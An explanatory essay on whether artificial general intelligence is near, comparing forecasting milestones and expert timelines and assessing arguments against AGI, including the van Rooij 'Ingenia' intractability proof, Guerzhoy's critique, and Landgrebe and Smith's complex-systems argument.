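# Is Artificial General Intelligence Near? Why Experts and Forecasters Disagree, and How to Weigh Theory Against Trends

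## What counts as AGI, and how far apart the forecasts are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Unlike a chess program, which can only play chess, an AGI could also draft a contract, find the error in a company's accounts and plan a biology experiment. Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that during the 1990s, a low point for AI research, the idea belonged to a small community whose colleagues thought them eccentric. It has since become a commercial goal. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) quote this as one of many definitions. They object that the term has no precise meaning and that definitions tend to suit the financial interests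 of whoever offers them.

Informed people disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. A few think it exists now, while Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold that it is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible. Some of the disagreement, though not all, comes from people using the term to mean different things. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt et al. (2026) observe that even colleagues with similar backgrounds and the same evidence often disagree widely about dates.

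### Models, benchmarks and median dates

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. During training, a computer runs the model on a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further on dialogues and on problems with checkable answers, and often connect it to tools such as a web browser so that it can carry out tasks.

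Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers call running a model "inference", so a model's inference cost is the price of the computing it uses to answer.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. SWE-bench, which Landgrebe and Smith describe, consists of 2,294 software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults in it. For each problem, the model has to write a repair that passes the project's own automatic tests. A high score shows that a system can solve those problems under those conditions, but it doesn't establish whether the system could hold down a programmer's job.

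Forecasters express their views as a timeline, a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated milestone. They usually summarize it by its median, the date by which they think the milestone has a 50% chance of having happened. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) built a timeline from a late-2023 survey of AI researchers. They asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability (say, a 10% chance within ten years), fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, and averaged the curves. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the average curve reached 50% in 2047. The same curve gave a 10% chance by 2027, so a mid-century median is compatible with taking seriously the possibility that such machines arrive within a few years.

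### The tests behind the forecasts

One fairly exact test comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which presents a spring 2026 wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional who was better than nine in ten of their colleagues in 2025. It must do so in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, and its inference cost must be no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. A system that excelled at law but fell short in accountancy would therefore fail, while mainly physical occupations such as plumbing are excluded. A footnote to the same post defines the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks,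 which is a higher standard of skill but a vaguer standard of breadth.

Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Read literally, this includes physical work such as wiring a house, and it excludes a machine that does a job very well but costs twice a worker's wage. The question is about feasibility, so HLMI could arrive years before employers adopt it.

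The researchers also asked a smaller group of respondents when machines could do every *occupation*, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The median date was 2116, 69 years later than the median for HLMI. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, though they suspect the framing of the questions. If they are right, a change of wording can move a forecast by decades.

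Other forecasters have largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) provides working tests for them. AI reaches the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone when a company would rather rely only on automated AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The system must do all of a project's coding and, using only a small share of the company's compute, match the top human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The test does not cover unrelated fields such as medicine or tax law. The group cares about this milestone because it could start an intelligence explosion, which is rapid, self-reinforcing progress driven by AI doing the research that improves AI.

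Its broader milestone is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The working definition is a system that, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

A hypothetical AI system works only through a computer. In every desk occupation, it beats the 90th-percentile professional on 92% of the tasks, and running it costs three times as much as employing a person. In AI research, it is bad at deciding which experiments are worth running, among other tasks.

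This system narrowly passes the LEAP test. It is not HLMI, because it costs more than a human and cannot wire a house. It is not a superhuman AI researcher either, because humans still have to choose the experiments. It also falls short of the top-expert milestone, because some of the work in each job still needs a person. If its developers raised it to the level of the world's best at AI research, within the permitted compute, and changed nothing else, it would become a superhuman AI researcher. It would still fail the HLMI test, and its performance in law and accounting would be unchanged.

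### The claim that AGI is already here

Four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a *Nature* comment in February 2026 that language models already amount to AGI. According to Johnson's account for their university, they start from the standard people apply to one another. General intelligence by that standard requires breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. It does not require perfection, since experts make mistakes in their own fields. It also does not require mastery of everything, a humanlike architecture or superhuman ability, since no individual person would meet all three requirements.

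The four then sort the evidence into three tiers of rising difficulty. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The Turing test probes this kind of ability by having people guess whether they are chatting with a human or a machine. In one such experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any human makes. Chen and colleagues hold that leading models had met the lower two tiers, and that this is enough to count as AGI.

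They also answer the standard objections by comparing models with people. They respond to the objection that models confidently state falsehoods by noting that humans have false memories and cognitive biases. To the objection that models have no body, they reply that the physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and this didn't count against his intelligence.

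Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this changes the meaning of the term. AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and a good score on a known test is weak evidence of that, particularly once developers have trained their models towards the test. They also cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give a firm verdict. Two raters can therefore agree on most cases and still differ on those where a mistake is most likely.

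A later result has weakened part of their reply. They played down AI's mathematical results as solutions to isolated problems, some of them merely obscure, but in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed an AI-generated, computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Their complaint about unreliability does not depend on mathematics, though. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) also points out that the proof came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the product that OpenAI had just released and then used to formalize and verify the result. The work was split between two models, and abilities spread over several systems do not amount to one general system.

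A different kind of objection concerns what produces the behaviour. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as equally mysterious, even though people built the models and know that they work by statistically predicting text. In Vannacci's view, that principle already explains the output, so the explanation doesn't need to include intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim in *Nature* to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is, roughly, whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour.

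Vannacci's argument proves less than it seems to. Knowing how engineers trained a model is very different from knowing how it solves a given problem, and Bergen, one of the four, says that nobody has a detailed account of how these abilities emerged. The same reasoning would also seem to imply that humans aren't intelligent if neuroscientists ever explained human thought entirely through cells and chemistry. Vannacci avoids this by holding that the concept of intelligence comes from the human case, which amounts to a decision about how to use the word.

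The dispute over mechanism matters little for forecasting dates, because the LEAP and HLMI tests concern what a system can do and at what price, and a system could pass them whether or not it understands anything. Chen and colleagues could also be right without any of the forecasts being wrong, because a model at their expert tier may still fail at much of an ordinary office job. Executives have added to the confusion. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society notes that neither named a test. The model's results were uneven, at 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use.

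Musser usefully distinguishes such claims by treating generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Someone who cares mainly about generality can reasonably say AGI arrived several years ago, while someone who requires the ability of top experts may think it hasn't arrived yet.

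### Five positions and three questions

At the early end of the forecasts, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for "full automation" (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

| When | Who holds this view | Milestone meant |
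|---|---|---|
| Already here | Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | Breadth and depth of ability comparable to an individual human's |
| 2027 to 2028 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher, likely in 2027; AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, 35–65% likely before 2028 |
| Around 2040 | Ege Erdil | Full automation |
| Around 2050 | The median expert on the LEAP panel | AGI by the 90th-percentile test, if it comes before 2100 |
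| Never | Landgrebe and Smith | A machine with human-level general intelligence |

In the LEAP row, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and named 2050 as the median date if that happens. If we treat the two answers as one person's beliefs, the overall chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. Without that condition, the chance therefore reaches 50% later, somewhere between 2050 and 2065 on the panel's figures.

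The forecasts would still differ if everyone used the same definition. Patel asked both Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20%, and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. They do disagree about what will happen, but much less than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest.

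People who argue about AGI often confuse three questions: whether it is possible at all, whether present methods can reach it, and when it will come. Landgrebe and Smith say AGI is impossible, and if they are right, there is no arrival date to forecast. Vannacci denies that today's language models are intelligent but says explicitly that AGI may be possible in principle. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, doubts present systems because he thinks a truly intelligent machine should not need the whole internet to learn. He is objecting to the method, not claiming that AGI will never come. The LEAP figures also fail to separate possibility from timing, because the 20% probability that the median expert leaves over covers both "never" and "in the next century".

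Someone can doubt present methods and still expect AGI soon. Kokotajlo accepts that current systems learn inefficiently from data, but he expects AI to take over AI research first, and thinks such weaknesses will then "melt away relatively quickly" as progress accelerates.

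## The proof that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use a mathematical proof to argue that AGI is possible in principle but would take more computation to create than anyone could ever supply. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves as people do must exist, but they argue that no engineer could find it in a realistic time by learning from examples of human behaviour. They intend the proof to cover every learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet, so it would rule out much more than language models.

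The argument comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger.

### P, NP and the worst case

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses map colouring as an example of a problem whose solutions are easy to check. The problem is to colour every country on a map using only three colours, so that no two neighbours match. A map of 50 countries has fewer than 150 borders, which a computer can check instantly. Finding a colouring seems much harder. There are 3⁵⁰ ways to colour the map, so a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 23 million years to try them all, and each additional country would triple that time.

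The class P contains the problems that some algorithm always solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Map colouring is in NP because a finished colouring is such a proof. Most theorists believe that P and NP are different classes, but nobody has proved it.

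A reduction converts any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that solving the second also solves the first. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Three-colouring is NP-hard, so a fast method for three-colouring maps would also give a fast method for finding a route that visits every station of a subway network exactly once, and for solving every other problem in NP. If P and NP differ, no such method exists, and three-colouring is intractable.

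These definitions all concern the worst case. An algorithm counts as fast only if it is fast on every possible map, including maps designed to defeat it. The real map of Europe is easy. Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border one another, so three colours cannot be enough, and a program that looks for groups of four countries like this finds the answer immediately.

### Dr Ingenia's task

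Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from records of human behaviour. Each record pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Ingenia draws these pairs from a probability distribution D, which captures what people do in different situations, and the data contain no errors or sampling bias. Ingenia may use any learning method at no cost.

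To make this precise, the authors encode each situation s as a string of up to n binary digits and each behaviour as a string of fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the smaller set that a human might display in situation s. A number K limits the length of the program that Ingenia can store. The problem they call AI-by-Learning is to find a program no longer than K, for an algorithm A, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

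Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A responds to a randomly drawn situation in a way that a human might. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the score that blind guessing would achieve, and ε(n) is how much better than that A must do. Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be small, as long as they shrink no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n.

This is a very weak requirement. Suppose that every situation is a yes-or-no question to which humans give only one answer, that n is 100, and that ε and δ both equal 1/n. Then A has to match the human answer 51% of the time, and Ingenia's method may fail to produce such an A in 99 attempts out of 100. The proof also allows A to run quickly, so any difficulty must come from finding the program.

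### The reduction

The proof shows that a fast solution to AI-by-Learning would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a size limit k and a source of examples, each a string of n binary digits labeled 0 or 1. The task is to tell which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. In the perfect case, some efficient program no longer than k predicts every label correctly. In the chance case, no program within that limit, however long it runs, beats a coin toss by more than a tiny margin, which can be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ for strings of 10,000 digits.

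Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are almost as different as they could be.

Now suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method M. To decide an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, we treat the strings as situations, the labels as behaviours and k as the memory limit K. We run M on examples from the source and test the resulting program on fresh examples. We repeat this many times and keep the best score.

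In the perfect case a good program exists, so each run has at least probability δ(n) of finding one that beats chance. If that probability is 1%, 500 runs will produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. In the chance case no such program exists, so every run fails. A best score clearly above 50% therefore identifies the perfect case. The number of runs and tests grows only polynomially, so a fast M would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, and through it for every problem in NP. The paper concludes that M cannot exist, a result it calls the Ingenia theorem.

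The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Assuming that P and NP differ is not quite enough, because Hirahara's reduction and the repeated runs of M both use random choices. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, describes both assumptions as widely believed but unproven.

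In Hirahara's hard instances, finding some rule that fits the examples is easy, because Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, will do it. The hard part is deciding whether a *short* program can express such a rule. AI-by-Learning inherits this difficulty through the limit K, so an engineer who could use a somewhat longer program would avoid the difficulty in these particular instances. Nobody has proved that learning remains NP-hard when the learner can return a program of any reasonable length, and Hirahara describes a fundamental obstacle to proving it. Newer hardness results by Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026), in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, need two further unproven assumptions. The good reasons to think that some rules are beyond every feasible learner come mostly from cryptography.

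### What the authors conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues treat their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Engineers work with messy data from the internet, have no guarantee that a suitable program exists within their chosen design, and want much more than slightly better-than-chance performance. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the idealized problem is intractable, the real one must be at least as hard. A method might work for very simple situations, but scaling it up to human-level complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of time and data.

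The proof is aimed mainly at the claim that AGI is inevitable. Anyone who makes that claim must at least have a feasible procedure for finding AGI, which the theorem is supposed to rule out. The theorem is also meant to rule out building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could feasibly model language, perception and reasoning separately and then feasibly join the parts, they would have a feasible method for the whole, which would contradict the theorem.

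They call existing AI systems "decoys" and infer that these systems must be wrong in exponentially many situations, because engineers built them with feasible procedures, which cannot produce a solution to an intractable problem. They expect AI to repeatedly look human-like in casual tests and then fail rigorous ones. They worry chiefly that psychologists who use such systems as models of the mind, or as substitutes for human participants, will end up with a distorted picture of human thought.

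The claim about existing systems is much stronger than the usual complaint that chatbots make mistakes. It means they fail even the theorem's own standard of beating random choice by a small margin. Yet a chatbot's reply to an ordinary question is already far more likely to be something a person might say than a random string of letters. A defender of the claim could answer that the theorem concerns growth, so the failure has to appear as situations become more complex. But a theorem of this kind does not specify how complex they must become, and that level could lie far beyond anything an office job involves.

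AI-by-Learning also measures likeness to humans, whereas most forecasts concern competence. A chess program that finds moves no human would consider scores badly by Ingenia's criterion. A system that outperforms people in an unfamiliar way isn't marked down under the LEAP panel's criterion, which compares its work with that of professionals.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof does not establish its main claim. He objects to how the proof uses the distribution D. His critique has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper.

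In the Dr Ingenia thought experiment, D is the distribution of human behaviour. But in the reduction, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time, and it need not have any connection to human behaviour. A method might learn very well from human data and still fail on Hirahara's artificial strings. The reduction would then fail, because it requires the method to succeed on those strings.

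The proof works if M has to learn "regardless of the distribution", as the original paper's appendix specifies. But AI-by-Learning then becomes the problem of learning any efficiently computable pattern. Its intractability would show that some such patterns are not feasible to learn, which computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. It would not show that human-like intelligence is one of them, just as the NP-hardness of three-colouring does not show that the map of Europe is hard to colour.

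Guerzhoy tests the argument by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with what they show. The photographs replace the situations, the labels replace the behaviours, and the rest of the proof stays the same. Every step still holds, because none of them used any fact about human behaviour. The conclusion would then be that no feasible method can learn to label these photographs even slightly better than chance. But Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to label them well in 2012.

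Guerzhoy also gives a simpler example, which is deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can do this for images of any size by averaging the pixels, but the same substitution in the proof would imply that the task is intractable. This example avoids two possible replies about ImageNet, that it is intractable and engineers succeeded anyway, or that a theorem about how computation grows with input size has no bearing on one fixed collection of photographs.

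Van Rooij and her co-authors do not appear to have answered the critique in print. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has suggested in a social media post that it matters that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample efficiently. This does restrict the proof, but only loosely, because it still allows sources of gibberish that no person would produce. A better defence could draw on the original paper, which points out that people can produce endlessly many new thoughts and sentences, and that with pen and paper they can in principle compute anything that is computable. If so, human behaviour might include the hard patterns too.

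### Three barriers to a repair

Guerzhoy thinks that someone could try to repair the proof, but he sees serious barriers. One is that proving human behaviour is intractable to learn would require a mathematical description of it, which nobody has. What people do know about it suggests a great deal of structure. For example, natural images have characteristic statistics, and human chess moves follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy says that a proof that human behaviour is nevertheless "almost" arbitrary would be highly interesting, but the paper does not contain one.

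The pen-and-paper defence has a different problem, which is that an unlearnable part of human behaviour may not be interesting. If people encrypted messages by hand with a one-time pad, a secret string of random digits, no learner could predict the result without seeing the pad. Neither could a human observer, so the example shows no gap between machines and people. Learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps that people write down. It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms or mostly use known ones, whose code a learner could find in its training data.

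The remaining barrier is inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to prefer some explanations of the data over others. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarizes the standard results on this subject, the no-free-lunch theorems. They show that all learning methods perform equally well on average if every possible learning problem is equally likely.

Suppose, for example, a rule gives each of the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 a label of 0 or 1. A learner sees that 00 and 01 have the label 0 and that 10 has the label 1. Two rules fit these labels, one that gives 11 the label 0 and one that gives it the label 1. If all rules are equally likely, any guess about 11 is right half the time. A learner inclined to assume that only the first digit matters will guess 1, and it will usually be right if real rules tend to be that simple.

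Convolutional networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012, detect the same small visual patterns everywhere in a picture. This bias suits photographs but would be little use on images with scrambled pixels. Similarly, a learning method might have a bias that suits human behaviour, even if a blind search through all programs would be intractable. Guerzhoy concedes that engineers may never find such a bias, but argues that nobody has proved they can't.

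He does not claim that AGI is feasible to learn, either. He says nobody has shown that the distribution of human behaviour is tractable, and he agrees with van Rooij and her co-authors that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. How much the disputed intractability proof should still lower one's confidence in AGI is a separate question.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes produced organisms with human-level language. If producing such organisms is intractable, then either the usual assumptions about P and NP are wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This fairly challenges the view that no physical process could feasibly produce a human-level mind. It has less force against the Ingenia theorem, because evolution produced minds without inferring them from records of their behaviour.

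### Why worst-case hardness often fails to predict practice

An early worst-case result about neural networks did little to predict what engineers could do with them. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts that Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that training a tiny network, with two hidden units and one output unit, is NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard. The problem was to decide whether any setting of the network's weights would classify a given set of examples perfectly. Engineers now train networks with billions of weights. They use smoother units than the ones in the theorem, accept an imperfect fit, and work with data that nobody chose to make training hard.

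Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for a list of variables meets every condition in a list. It is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely use SAT solvers to check computer chip designs, sometimes with more than a million variables. When a solver guesses the value of one variable, the conditions often force the values of many others. When the guesses lead to a contradiction, the solver finds the combination that caused it and avoids that combination from then on. Chip designs have a lot of regular structure, so a few guesses can settle many variables. The same programs can fail to finish in a reasonable time on random problems with only several hundred variables.

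Guerzhoy points out that SAT is NP-complete in general but easy when every condition involves at most two variables. The general result therefore doesn't show that any particular instance is hard. Showing that requires showing that the instance lacks helpful structure.

Protein structure prediction is a similar case. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists want to predict the shape it folds into from its sequence. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold is NP-complete even in a simplified model where the chain lies on a grid. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many test proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It had learned from roughly 170,000 known structures and did not have to work for every possible chain. Evolution favours proteins that fold reliably, so natural sequences are not a random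 sample of the possible ones. AlphaFold's success does not contradict the theorem, because the program is not guaranteed to find the best fold for an arbitrary chain.

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, lists several ways around an NP-hard problem, including approximate answers, rules of thumb and regularities in the particular instance. Approximation does not help against the Ingenia theorem because the theorem's standard is already barely above chance. Using regularities does help, because the proof does not take into account whatever structure human behaviour has.

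None of this shows that human behaviour is easy to learn. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that theorems about average difficulty are much harder to prove than those about the worst case, because they depend on how often each kind of instance comes up. Researchers know little about those frequencies for the problems of ordinary human life. Some problems are also hard in the typical case, and cryptographers look for them.

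### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

Hardness results can also fail because of their assumptions. Until October 2026, many of them relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves three variables. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case running time of any 3-SAT algorithm grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant.

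On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the hypothesis by its AI, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found without human input. The exponent in that algorithm's running time grows more slowly than n, but the running time can still outgrow every polynomial, as 2 to the power √n does. 3-SAT may therefore well be intractable, and P versus NP is still open.

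Hirahara cites two earlier results by Rahul Ilango that show how such a refutation affects work that relied on the hypothesis. Ilango had used the hypothesis to show that finding the smallest logical formula for a given function is hard, and that result is now unsupported. He had also used it to show the hardness of a related problem about circuits, where the function is only partly specified. Hirahara later proved that problem NP-hard without the hypothesis, so there is still evidence that it is hard.

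Through Hirahara's result on Perfect-vs-Chance, the Ingenia theorem depends on the assumption that NP is not contained in BPP, rather than on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That assumption is weaker than a claim about exponential running times, and the October refutation does not refute it. If it were false, the proof that AI-by-Learning is intractable would fail. A proof that P and NP differ would come close to confirming the assumption, but theorists would also have to show that random choices don't give algorithms much extra power, which most of them believe.

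The refutation does make the word "astronomical" harder to defend. The theorem's assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods. To argue that an NP-hard problem takes a specific exponential amount of time, theorists commonly relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and they now need a weaker replacement. Even if someone proved that NP is not contained in BPP, Guerzhoy's objection would remain, because we would still not know whether human behaviour is one of the distributions that are hard to learn.

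## Arguments that no computer can match the human mind

Van Rooij and her co-authors accept that a program could behave like a human, but argue that finding one would take too long. Two other arguments do not depend on how long a computation takes. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that mathematics cannot describe the human mind well enough for anyone to build a machine that matches it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that a theorem of logic shows that human mathematicians can do something no computer can.

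### Landgrebe and Smith's premises

The fullest statement of Landgrebe and Smith's case is their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), now in its second edition. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's own university, reconstructs the argument from the first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023), and Landgrebe and Smith restated it in October 2026. In outline it runs:

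1. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running a mathematical model of that system.
2. The human mind is a complex system.
3. Nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. A machine with human-level intelligence would need an adequate model of the human mind.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

If nobody can supply the model, faster computers will not help. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so their argument does not appeal to a soul or anything else outside physics.

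Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as ordinary machines, whose behaviour engineers can predict from explicit equations. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists the seven features that their book uses to identify a complex system. The parts and boundaries of such a system change over time, and different kinds of part interact in different ways. Several physical forces act in it at once, and energy from outside keeps it from settling into equilibrium. Its behaviour depends on context. It is chaotic, so tiny initial differences can grow into large ones. It is also non-ergodic, which Landgrebe and Smith treat as the formal core of their case.

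In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare a machine's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which captures part of the weather and misses the rest. In a passage Simon quotes from their book, they still call an incomplete model adequate if its errors make no difference to its intended purpose.

### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

A process is ergodic if following one run for long enough gives the same average as looking across all possible runs. One person who rolls a die a million times will average about 3.5, and so will a million people who each roll once. In symbols, for a quantity X(t) that changes over time,

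lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

The left side is the average over time within a single run, and E[X] is the average across runs. A process is non-ergodic for that quantity if the two averages differ or the average over time never converges.

Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth across a very large crowd grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins as often as they lose loses 10% of their wealth every two rounds (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9), or about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150, while the typical player has about 52 cents. The average is so much higher because a few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the wealth.

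The gamble is still easy to model. A program needs only the two factors and the odds, and a learner who watched a few hundred rounds could estimate them well. Wealth is non-ergodic here, but the rule that produces it never changes. Landgrebe and Smith warn against using this simple case as a guide to real complex systems, which they think lack such regularity. But then their argument depends on the lack of regularity rather than on non-ergodicity itself, and they need to show that human behaviour has too little regularity for a machine to learn.

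### From training data to later use

Landgrebe and Smith use non-ergodicity to explain why machines that learn from past data will let their users down. Training minimizes the average error on n examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the model, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the right answer and ℓ measures how far off the model's answer is. Users care about a different number, R(f), which is the expected error on the cases they will actually bring to the model. The first number is a reliable estimate of the second only if the examples and the later cases come from the same probability distribution. A spam filter that learned from last year's email, for instance, may miss a new kind of fraud. Landgrebe and Smith hold that people and their surroundings produce novelty of this sort all the time, so no sample of past behaviour can ever be good enough.

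Engineers call this problem distribution shift. It is a common cause of failure, but it is not the same as non-ergodicity. A model trained only on summer temperatures will fail in winter even if the seasons repeat perfectly, and a model of Peters's gamble will keep working even though wealth in the gamble is non-ergodic. The equations also do not prove the argument's conclusion. They show that a low error in training does not guarantee a low error in use, but not that the error in use must be high, let alone higher than a person's.

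People also learn from the past and then act in a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to a new situation "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. It is reasonable to hold machines to this standard, but Landgrebe and Smith still need to explain why only a brain could meet it.

### Universal approximation and the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

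Defenders of neural networks often cite the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published in 1989. They proved that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs and any margin of error above zero, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin at every input in the range, provided that its units apply a suitable non-linear operation. If human behaviour is a continuous function from situations to responses, some network can match it to within any chosen margin of error.

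Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem but reject the inference drawn from it. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It applies to a fixed function on a bounded range of inputs, whereas new kinds of input keep appearing in the world. It also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, and they doubt that one exists for human beings.

They are right about training, and van Rooij and her co-authors rely on the same gap between a program existing and someone finding it. The doubt about a stable function is less convincing. Someone may answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday, but a function can take the person's history as part of its input and return probabilities instead of a single answer. Language models already take the earlier part of a conversation as input.

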